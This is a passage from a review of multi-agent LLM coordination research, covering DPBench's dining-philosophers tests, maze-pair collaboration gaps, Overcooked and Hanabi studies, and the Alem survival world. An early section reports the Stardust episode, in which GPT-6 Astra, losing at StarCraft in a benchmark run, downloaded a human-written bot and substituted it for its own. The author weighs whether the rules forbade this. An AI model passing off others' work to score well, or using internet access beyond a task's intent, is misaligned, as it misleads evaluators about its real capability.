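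The small number of models also limits comparisons with other benchmarks. In September, McPheeters reported strong correlations with four public coding benchmarks. In October, the scores no longer tracked Terminal-Bench, one of the best known, and correlated at only 0.26 with a general index of model intelligence. McPheeters suggests that developers may tune their models for the most popular tests. But with nine models, a measured correlation of 0.26 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

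### The Stardust episode

Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that on 2 October 2026, between the two versions, spectators were watching StarSkirmish games between GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. According to Kotzer, Astra was doing badly when it downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and substituted it for its own. Other outlets then retold Kotzer's account.

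McPheeters announced the same day that he was removing the downloaded code and would let the model continue. In a post reproduced in Kicevski's *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (2026), he wrote that he was "rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated". According to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), he noticed the swap quickly, but none of the reports explains how. They also differ on whether Astra only tried to use Stardust or actually ran it.

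Kotzer reports that a few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Two days later he asked in a post whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, then answered that it could not. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes both posts, but neither names the opponent, so it is unclear how they fit with the earlier success.

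It is also unclear whether Astra broke a rule. Kicevski writes that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one. This is a natural reading, but he doesn't quote an instruction saying so. The description McPheeters had published six days earlier listed a command line and a text editor as the models' tools, and mentioned neither internet access nor limits on reusing code. The models were free to read the demo bots' code. The live run also lasted much longer than the standard hour, so its instructions may have differed in other ways. Astra must have had some internet access to download anything. In version 0.2, McPheeters turned off the web tools and allowed no other internet access.

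Whatever the rules were, McPheeters had good reason to remove the code, because the contest is supposed to measure what a model can write in the time it has. An entry that was simply Stardust would have scored about 100 on the September scale, but that score would have measured Nielsen's work.

Much of the press coverage went further than these facts. The claim that Astra got frustrated appears in a spectator's post that Kotzer quotes, and none of the reports includes any of the model's reasoning from the run. We know that it lost and then downloaded a better bot, but a model could do that without anything like frustration, because it was the quickest way to win. Kotzer also writes that the model resorted to "lie, cheat and steal", but describes no lie. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) calls the download stealing, although tournaments routinely publish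 the source code of competing bots.

"Cheating" would be the right word if the instructions ruled out finished bots, or if Astra understood that McPheeters wouldn't want one. The prompt and the log of the run might show whether either was true. Researchers could also repeat the run with an explicit ban on other people's bots, with explicit permission to use them, and with no mention of them. If Astra downloaded Stardust despite the ban, that would be much stronger evidence of a tendency to cheat than the October episode.

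## DPBench: agents that must choose at the same moment

When a team of models loses at StarCraft, poor coordination is hard to isolate from the many other possible causes. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) is a simpler test in which a few agents need the same cutlery, with no map, economy or enemy. It is based on the dining philosophers, a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set as an exam question in 1965.

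### The dining philosophers

Five philosophers sit around a table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs both adjacent forks, but can pick up only one at a time and can't take one out of a neighbour's hand.

The obvious procedure is for each philosopher to take the left fork, then the right one, and then eat. As Dijkstra explains in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971), if all five get hungry at the same time, each takes the left fork and then waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. Nobody lets go, so they wait forever. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. The philosophers stand for programs, and the forks for anything that only one program can use at a time.

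Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no fixed procedure can rule out deadlock if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. In their proof, the philosophers act one after another around the table, and each step involves a single fork. Because they all start in the same state and follow the same procedure, their states still match after every round. All five can't eat at once, so none of them ever eats.

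### Five copies and a coin

A simplified version shows how much depends on the agents choosing differently. Suppose five agents each reach once, at the same moment, for the left or the right fork. They are stuck only if all five choose the same side, because otherwise at least one of them can get a second fork. If each agent independently chooses left with probability $q$, the chance of deadlock is

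$$P = q^5 + (1-q)^5.$$

Identical agents with the rule "take the left fork" have $q = 1$ and always deadlock. If each of the five agents instead picks a fork by tossing a fair coin, the chance of deadlock is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. More reasoning doesn't prevent deadlock if it leads every agent to the same choice.

Language models' choices are usually somewhat random because the software samples each word from several candidates, but the options aren't necessarily equally likely. A model that chooses left 98% of the time would still deadlock in 90% of cases.

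There are several ways to break the symmetry:

- **Randomness.** In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each philosopher tosses a coin, waits for the fork on that side and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it too and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again. The probability of permanent deadlock is zero, though an unlucky individual can still starve.
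- **An order.** The forks have numbers, and everyone takes the lower-numbered one first. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 then starts on the opposite side from the others.
- **An outside arbiter.** A waiter decides who may pick up forks.
- **Messages that arrive in time.** One philosopher can announce a plan to go right, but the others must hear this before they reach for a fork.

Reasoning alike helps agents when they have to match each other's choices, as at Alem's two-agent construction sites. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model tended to choose the same action, which helped in games such as the stag hunt but hurt in games where they needed to take different roles.

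### From puzzle to benchmark

In DPBench, each philosopher is a copy of the same language model. At every step, it receives its name, the number of meals it has eaten and the status of its two forks. It writes brief reasoning and then grabs the left or right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. The default prompt includes the puzzle's name, a warning about deadlock and instructions to maximize the group's meals and share them fairly.

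The first version, from February 2026, had eight conditions, in which agents acted simultaneously or in turn, in groups of three or five, and with or without messages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. They concluded that the models coordinated well when taking turns but failed when they had to act simultaneously, with deadlock rates of 95–100% in some conditions. They attributed the deadlocks to "convergent reasoning", in which the agents independently arrive at the same strategy. Messages did not solve the problem and sometimes seemed to make it worse.

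In June, Hasan and BusiReddyGari posted a revised version under the new subtitle *Structural Determinants of Multi-Agent LLM Coordination Under Simultaneous Resource Contention*. It has more models and a baseline that chooses actions at random. These are the revised results for five agents with the default prompt and no messages, from 20 episodes per condition for the original three models and 30 for the others:

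| Agents | Deadlock, acting at once | Meals per step, acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

When acting at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than agents choosing at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still completed more meals than the random agents.

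If the two versions agree on these conditions, the February version's rates above 95% must have come from groups of three or from groups with messages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari later dropped the groups of three from the main paper because even random agents deadlocked about 60% of the time, so the results showed little about strategy.

Turn-taking helps agents avoid deadlock because DPBench shows each agent both of its forks. When the last agent's turn comes, it can see that one of its forks is taken, so it can wait and let a neighbour eat. Deadlock is still possible, since five agents can each take the left fork in turn. Claude did no better taking turns than acting simultaneously, which contradicts the first version's main finding. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that Claude and Grok tend to wait by default when they take turns. If so, these groups stalled because the agents were too cautious,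 rather than because they all grabbed forks at once.

### What changed in the revision

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 | the same, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick |
| Random baseline | not among the agents listed | included |
| Group sizes | 3 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Messages | off or on | none, one, three or five rounds |
| Metrics | six | four |
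| Main explanation for deadlock | convergent reasoning | the protocol |

The new explanation rests mainly on experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the results below are for agents acting at once, in groups of five unless the table gives another number:

| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt without goals or warning | 100% | 0.00 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
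| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' actions | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Different first fork for odd and even numbers | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents | 10% | 1.11 |

Timing probably explains much of the difference between one round of messages and three. Judging from the printed prompts, agents in the one-round condition send a message together with their action, so their neighbours read it only after they have acted too. With three rounds, agents discuss their plans before acting. The February finding that communication doesn't help may therefore apply only to messages that arrive too late. Llama 4 Maverick deadlocked more often with one round, in 28 of 30 episodes instead of 23, but a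 gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

The odd-even rule produced the most meals of any five-agent condition, and the same number in every episode. This shows that Gemini can follow a solution when the prompt supplies it. Each agent must know its number to follow the rule. The prompt doesn't give the number separately, so it was presumably part of the agent's name. If the default prompt used the same names, the agents could have used them to break the tie, but mostly didn't.

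The advice to predict what the neighbours will do also includes a suggestion to wait if everyone seems likely to grab, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the prediction or the suggestion prevented the deadlocks.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model deadlocks. Their experiments show that the protocol has a large effect. But under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, a gap too large to be chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested most of the changes only on Gemini, so other models might respond differently.

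The fairness score needs careful interpretation because it depends on how equally the agents share the meals. Groups that never ate therefore got a perfect score of 1, while groups with the odd-even rule scored only 0.41.

### Did the copies really think alike?

A high deadlock rate is weaker evidence of identical reasoning than it may appear. In the one-shot example, a 90% rate with five agents implies that almost every choice is the same. Doubling the group would then reduce the rate only to 81%, but in DPBench the rate fell to 10%.

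The likely reason is that an episode has many steps. Suppose a group gets 30 chances to deadlock, and each agent independently chooses left 57% of the time. Five agents would then deadlock in about 90% of episodes and ten agents in about 11%. These numbers are invented, and real agents can also wait or release a fork, but the example shows that even a slight preference for one side could produce results like Gemini's.

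The prompt without goals or a warning gives better evidence. In all 20 episodes, the group deadlocked before anyone had eaten, which would be almost impossible if the agents had been choosing by coin toss. Hasan and BusiReddyGari have published logs of every action, so researchers could check how often all five agents make the same first move. Testing mixed teams would also be useful.

Copies of a model don't always agree, either. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two copies with different roles need a shared code, such as "light on" for a cat. They could create one by listing the animals and signals in the same order, but they often disagreed about the order. So copies can choose the same action when they need to differ and different actions when they need to match, a combination that *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls the symmetry trap. The paper reports that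 agents escape the trap more reliably by reasoning from the scene they all share than by predicting one another. When agents had to divide targets among themselves, randomness in the model's sampling was not enough to make them choose different ones.

Results are much better when the situation distinguishes the agents. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle who would get a contested goal. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts, and with Gemma 4 12B they did so in 99%. Similar reasoning helps here because the agents succeed by naming the same winner. Teams also finished sooner on average than with a rule that always favoured the lowest-numbered agent. But both Llama models did worse than a simple greedy program without a language model.

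### Files, accounts and machines

The philosophers deadlock because each holds one fork while waiting for another. Agents that share files often don't hold them exclusively, so they run into different problems. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that read the same file and fix different parts of it. Each saves a complete new copy, and the second copy overwrites the first agent's fix. Similarly, two agents that both see $100 in a shared account might each spend $80 and overdraw it.

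Yang and colleagues point out that a model may think for minutes, while its actions take milliseconds. Others can change the files while it is thinking. Agents that never act at exactly the same moment may therefore still face much the same problem as DPBench's simultaneous agents, because each chooses without seeing what the others have just done.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure on a live computing cluster. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and another had to make a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the test copy existed, and the second copied its service before the repair. Both reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty version. The agents had different tasks, so identical reasoning didn't cause the failure.

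Across ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. The classical remedy is to lock everything an agent reads or changes until the agent has finished. This caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, as in the philosophers' problem, and the agents were only 4% faster than when working one at a time. Lyu and colleagues' own system instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, so that it can repair the affected work. This was 40% faster than working one at a time and almost as reliable. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, which rejects an edit if the files the agent read have since changed.

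*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes the closest practical parallel to identical choices. Sixteen copies of Claude worked on the same code, and each reserved a task by creating a file. If two tried to reserve the same task, the version-control system acted as the arbiter and made the second choose another. This worked well while there were many separate tasks. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, and every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle a random selection of the files, which left the agents with different bugs to work on.

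Shared machines can also fail without any deadlock, simply because too many agents use them at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) shows that it is safe for all agents to follow the same random rule if their draws are independent, but that similar reasoning about a shared history makes their choices correlated. For $N$ agents who each use a machine with probability $p$, and whose choices have a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the standard deviation of the number of users is

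$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}.$$

With 100 agents and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 5 if the choices are independent and about 16.5 if their correlation is 0.1. A machine that can serve 65 agents would almost never be overloaded in the first case, but would be nearly a fifth of the time in the second.

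## Maze pairs: models that do well alone and worse together

Giving the same task to one agent alone is a direct way to tell poor teamwork from inability to do the task. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) did this with mazes and found that almost every model did worse with a partner. Most earlier partner tests lacked this comparison and changed the game or the partner instead.

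### Kitchens and card games

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested models in four cooperative games. These included Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions into a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, and the full version of Hanabi, the card game from LLMArena in which players can't see their own cards. Paired with a copy of itself, GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained by self-play in three of five Overcooked kitchens. In Hanabi it averaged only 13.3 of 25 points, compared with about 24 for trained agents. Agashe and colleagues suggest that a cook can mostly act on what is visible in the kitchen, whereas a Hanabi player has to work out what the partner believes.

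They then changed the partner. SAD, a Hanabi agent trained by self-play, averaged 23.7 points with a copy of itself but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar agents. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two agents. Agashe and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to new partners, but the evidence is thin because each average comes from three games. The two unfamiliar agents were also probably much better players than GPT-4-turbo, since their training method can produce agents that average 24 with copies of themselves. Better partners should have raised GPT-4-turbo's score. It hardly rose, which may mean that GPT-4-turbo and these partners worked poorly together.

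*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the kitchen so that the cooks depend on each other. They work in separate areas with different equipment and share only a counter, and only one cook knows the recipe. The 30 recipes have six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o, the best of ten models, completed 94% of its attempts at level 1, 68% at level 3 and 4% at level 6. Ten people who tried the tasks succeeded almost every time at all levels.

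Sun and colleagues also scored each request for help, and each response, by whether it brought the dish closer to completion. Most models were better at responding than at asking, but they were much better at asking when the same request came at the start of the recipe rather than later. This suggests that they have trouble keeping track of a long procedure, a problem that a cook working alone could also have. It would be useful to compare these results with those of one model controlling both cooks.

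### Why a stranger is harder than a copy

The signalling game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* shows how much copies can gain from a shared habit. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or off, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. (Both can also opt out for a small reward.) Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If $p$ is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling earns an average of

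$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only if $p$ is above 3/4. Copies with a fixed habit can have $p = 1$, so they should signal. Strangers with no reason to prefer either code have $p = 1/2$ and earn nothing on average, so they should remove the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat. This worked well with copies of itself but failed with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean a dog. Each model had reasoned that its own code was the natural one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. With this information, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

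Newer models can do much better with unfamiliar partners, at least when they write a program to play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had two hours to write a program that plays Overcooked V2, a version made for testing how well players work with unfamiliar partners. The agents knew their program would be paired with such partners, but they could practise only by pairing it with itself. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 points with their own training partner and 36 with a partner from another training run. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 and 191. Programs by different models also worked well together. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain these results, since Astra could not name any of the benchmark's kitchens.

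Hanabi was harder. With a bot that follows human players' conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points. The average rose to 20.3 when the agent could read a description of the conventions beforehand, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Playing with an unfamiliar partner is much easier when both sides know the same conventions. However, none of these programs converses with its partner, which the maze test requires.

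### Two halves of a maze

Davidson and colleagues use a 6×6 grid of open cells and walls, with a start and a goal. Each of two agents gets a copy in which question marks hide about half the cells, and together the copies show the whole maze. The agents talk for up to 50 turns. They move one step at a time, and a step counts only once both have agreed to it. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The prompt sets no format except a phrase to say at the goal, so the agents must work out how to name cells and who proposes the moves.

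Free conversation is hard to score automatically. GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and lists the moves on which the agents agreed. Code then interprets this list under many possible conventions, such as counting rows from the top or from the bottom, and keeps the most favourable result. Davidson and colleagues report how often the route reaches the goal, along with a partial score of

$$\frac{a-b}{a},$$

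where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $b$ is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that gets stuck two steps from the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model attempted the mazes alone with the complete map, alone with both half-maps, and with a copy of itself, where each copy had one half-map. The researchers ran each condition 100 times per model, and ran at least 50 games for each of a selection of mixed pairs.

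### A route in two coordinate systems

Here is an invented example on a 3×3 grid. S is the start, G the goal, # a wall and ? a hidden cell.

```
Whole maze    A's map    B's map
S . #         S . #      S ? ?
# . .         # ? ?      ? . .
. # G         ? ? G      . # G
```

With both half-maps, either agent could easily find the only route: right, down, right, down. But A names a cell by row and then column, while B gives the column first, and neither mentions it. The start is (1, 1) and the goal (3, 3) in both systems, so nothing looks wrong. A reports that (1, 2) is open. B reports that (2, 2) and (3, 2) are open. They agree on this route:

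| Agreed cell | What A means | What B means |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | right | down, into a wall that B can't see |
| (2, 2) | down to the centre | right to the centre |
| (3, 2) | down, into a wall that A can't see | right |
| (3, 3) | right to the goal | down to the goal |

The route hits a wall at the third step under A's system and at the first under B's. Having the grading code try both doesn't help, because no single system fits what both agents meant. A's system gives the better result, in which the route gets as far as the centre and has a partial score of (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5.

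Exchanging complete maps would have exposed the mistake. A would have listed a wall at (1, 3), the top right corner, and B would have looked for it in the bottom left corner and found an open cell. In a game that Davidson and colleagues print, two copies of Grok 3 mixed up rows and columns in much the same way, so even copies of the same model don't always use the same coordinate system.

### How much pairs lose

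About half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps, still working alone. Nearly all models did worse in pairs than alone. Davidson and colleagues plot the solo scores without listing them, so the exact drops are hard to give, but some were clearly large. GPT-4.1-mini could solve these mazes alone, yet two copies working together reached the goal in only 1% of games. Their average partial score was 0.39, so they usually made some progress before failing.

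GPT-5 was the main exception. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached the goal in 97% of games, and the other games failed only because the grading code did not recognize how the agents wrote coordinates.

Performance dropped most in pairs of the smallest models. GPT-5-nano's pairs succeeded in 5% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's in 4%, compared with 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Davidson and colleagues suspect distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Small size could be the cause instead, but they point to Grok 3 mini, which is reportedly not distilled and succeeded in 82% of games, while the larger Grok 3 succeeded in 13%. However, Grok 3 mini also reasons at length before it answers, and models that do so generally did better in pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

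A small chance of error on each move can greatly reduce a pair's success rate. If a route takes eight moves and a pair gets each move right with probability $r$, it reaches the goal with probability $r^8$. A pair that gets 95% of moves right would succeed 66% of the time, which matches the result for o3's pairs, and one that gets 83% right would succeed 23% of the time, which matches GPT-4.1's. This is only a rough guide, because real pairs can sometimes turn back after a detour.

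### Who speaks first

In mixed pairs, it matters which model opens the conversation. These are the shares of games in which the pair reached the goal:

| Stronger / weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Stronger starts | Weaker starts | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 / GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 52% | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5-nano | 97% | 65% | 51% | 5% |
| Grok 3 mini / GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 49% | 23% |
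| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Flash-Lite | 64% | 53% | 39% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 / Haiku 3.5 | 72% | 29% | 20% | 1% |

The difference for the two Claude models could be luck, but the one for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini is far too large for that. The pair does worse than the stronger model does alone, even though that model could refuse every bad move.

The opening messages suggest a reason. In one printed game, o3 starts by listing every cell with its coordinates, explains how it counts rows and columns, and asks about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1-mini starts by saying it can move right. When o3 goes second, it tends to adopt GPT-4.1-mini's style and plan one step at a time.

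A model that plays better alone isn't always a better partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes short messages, and with Flash-Lite as its partner it succeeded in 34% of the games it started. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model that writes more, succeeded in 53%. Grok 3 mini did well partly because it didn't accept its partner's mistakes. When a Gemini model wrongly claimed that a cell was a wall, Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini's own map had shown it as open, and Gemini corrected the error.

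Davidson and colleagues then tried a handover they call relay inference. A strong model started the conversation, and after two, four, six or eight turns a copy of the weak model took its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models. O3 had seen only half the maze by then, so it could not have given away the whole route. Having two weak models start and o3 take over from one of them was less effective, and o3 helped less the later it came in.

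The handover is better evidence for the value of a good start than the transcripts alone. Across 53 pairings, pairs that shared and merged their maps got further, with a correlation of 0.69, but strong models are more likely both to share maps and to solve mazes. In the handover, the weak models play nearly the whole game themselves. However, o3's printed openings also contain its entire half-map, so the weak partner has both halves, much as in the solo test. Researchers could test whether this is all that o3 contributes by instructing two weak models to begin by exchanging maps.

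### Is poor teamwork really the cause?

The solo test with two half-maps largely controls for the possibility that part of the drop comes from the split maps rather than from teamwork, because the single agent has to combine the same information. But that agent gets two neat grids, whereas each member of a pair learns about the other half through messages. It would help to also test pairs in which both agents have the complete map and only need to agree on moves. If they did well, the main problem would be exchanging information; if not, it would be reaching agreement.

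The solo agents also had an advantage because they could review and correct their route after answering, while a pair's agreed moves were final. Every prompt described the game as timed and included an instruction to "hurry up". This time pressure probably does little harm to an agent working alone, but it may lead a pair to skip exchanging maps. Running the pairs without it would show whether it matters. The length of the conversation seems less important, since most games ended after 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from reaching the 50-turn limit.

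Grading is noisier for pairs than for single agents. Davidson and colleagues had o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade a sample of games. At least one of them disagreed with GPT-4.1, the original grader, on 29% of the paired games it had marked as successes, but on only 5% of those it had marked as failures. For solo games, the figures were 9% and 3%. GPT-4.1 therefore graded more generously than the other two models, so replacing it would probably not have raised the pairs' scores.

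The grading code's known mistakes lower pairs' scores. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore, which the code counted as a failure, so that model's score of 23% is too low. Davidson and colleagues consider such cases rare. Grading errors can explain a gap as small as GPT-5's, but they are unlikely to explain a fall to 1% in a model that solves the mazes alone.

Other comparisons suggest that the problem is real. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two programming agents one feature each and compares them with a single agent that writes both. Every model did worse as a pair, and success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. *MT-PingEval* (2026) keeps total communication fixed and varies the number of turns. Models generally did no better with more turns, and often did worse, partly because they wasted words on apologies and uncritical agreement.

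*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on the mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them alone with the complete map, but almost none in pairs that exchanged full messages. The rules differed from the original ones, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Pairs did better when they sent only a probability for each direction, but only if a small trained program first adjusted these probabilities to match how often each direction was correct. For GPT-5.4-nano, little of the gain came from better teamwork. The correct move in these mazes is right or down 97% of the time, and a simple rule that replaced any preference for left or up with an even split between right and down worked about as well. With GPT-5, the adjusted probabilities did slightly better than the rule.

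A model can be a good teammate even if it rarely involves its partner. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four models each shared control of a maze with a person, and either player's avatar could head for the target. The models that were reliable alone almost always acted themselves when the person had no advantage, but involved the person in about 80% of their first decisions when the person's route was shorter. Command R, which was much weaker alone, didn't distinguish between the two cases.

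## Alem: separating coordination from general skill

The maze tests separated teamwork from general skill by comparing a pair with one model working alone. Alem, a survival world for three agents, does so within a single game by scoring joint tasks and ordinary progress separately. Tessera and colleagues released Alem in June 2026 and revised their paper in November. They found that a model can be fairly good at the game and still bad at the joint tasks.

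### How closely the agents depend on each other

The three agents are a forager, a miner and a warrior, and their world has nine levels. Tessera and colleagues classify the ways in which agents depend on each other by the time between two linked actions, $\Delta t = |t - t'|$:

- With a distant dependency, $\Delta t$ is large. One agent collects wood for a pickaxe, and much later another agent uses the pickaxe to mine stone.
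- With a handover, $\Delta t$ is small. One agent starts on a block of ore or a building, and another has to finish it within a few steps.
- With simultaneous action, $\Delta t = 0$. Two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step.

Simultaneous tasks can be "hard" or "soft". A hard task fails unless enough agents take part. One agent can complete a soft task alone, but agents get a bonus for acting together, so the choice is much like the one between hare and stag in the stag hunt.

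To cut a hard three-agent tree, the agents must stand on three different sides of it, face it and all choose the same action in one turn. They have to plan this in advance, because teammates see a message only on the next turn.

In each new episode, the game randomly chooses which trees, ores and monsters require coordination, what kind they require, and how many agents must take part. A model therefore can't succeed by memorizing where teamwork is necessary.

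### Raising the difficulty on the same map

Each role has its own specialities. Miners, for example, make pickaxes, and warriors make swords. The specialisation is soft, meaning that any agent can attempt any action. A specialist always succeeds, while others succeed with probability $1 - \alpha$ and so need $1/(1-\alpha)$ attempts on average. The same number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, also controls the other difficulty settings:

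| | Easy ($\alpha$ = 0.3) | Medium ($\alpha$ = 0.6) | Hard ($\alpha$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist's chance of success | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Average attempts for a non-specialist | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Chance that a lone agent fails at a soft task | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Time limit for a handover, in steps | 9–17 | 5–10 | 3–6 |

A higher $\alpha$ also makes it more likely that a task requires all three agents. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same, so a lower score on Hard can't be due to a worse map.

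The prompt lists all three success rates without indicating which one applies. In one game on Hard, a warrior played by Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that making a pickaxe might fail ("40% or whatever the config is") and planned to keep trying. With a 10% success rate, the warrior would have only a 47% chance of making one within six attempts, while the miner would have succeeded on the first.

### Why the percentages don't add up

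Ordinary achievements are worth 217 points in total and the 27 coordination achievements 159. The base and coordination percentages are shares of these two maximums, and the total percentage is a share of all 376 points. The total is therefore a weighted average of the other two:

$$\text{Total\%} = \frac{217 \times \text{Base\%} + 159 \times \text{Coord\%}}{376} \approx 0.58 \times \text{Base\%} + 0.42 \times \text{Coord\%}.$$

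Gemini's 13.8% for base and 17.5% for coordination on Hard give it a total of 15.4%.

The base score reflects some teamwork as well as individual skill. The coordination achievements cover only handovers and simultaneous tasks, so other teamwork, such as collecting wood for a teammate's pickaxe, helps raise the team's base score.

### Results for thirteen models

Each language model played in a team with two copies of itself. These are some of the results on Hard:

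| Players | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| MARL agents, 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| MARL agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
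| Scripted player that sees everything | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Human pilot | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score at every difficulty, but on Hard it tied for tenth place on coordination. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten episodes per difficulty, because its coordination score was also low on Easy (7.0%) and Medium (4.0%). GPT-5.4 did help its teammates by trading, which the coordination score doesn't count. It traded about 49 times per episode, more than any other model, compared with 29 for Gemini.

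The agents trained for 100 million steps had a profile similar to GPT-5.4's. Another 900 million steps hardly improved their base score but tripled their coordination score, so they evidently learned to survive long before they learned to work together.

Gemini matched the fully trained agents on coordination, but its prompt included the rules and recipes, and it could write messages in plain English. The trained agents had to discover everything by trial and error and could exchange only preset signals. These differences may explain why Gemini earned 7% of the available reward for joint construction and the trained agents earned none. Building a shelter, for example, takes 10 wood and 5 stone. Gemini's prompt included this recipe, which an untrained agent is unlikely to discover by chance.

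The models' average total was about 6% on all three difficulties, whereas the trained agents' fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too rarely for the difficulty of coordination to matter much.

A score of 100% is not a realistic target. The scripted player knows the whole map and controls all three characters, but it scored only 31.1% on Easy, and Gemini beat it on Hard.

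The human pilot gives a rough idea of what people can do. Three members of the research team played one session on Easy and one on Hard, both in the same world. They stopped the Hard session after 455 steps with everyone still alive, so they could have scored more. Gemini's games on Hard lasted about 1,100 steps on average.

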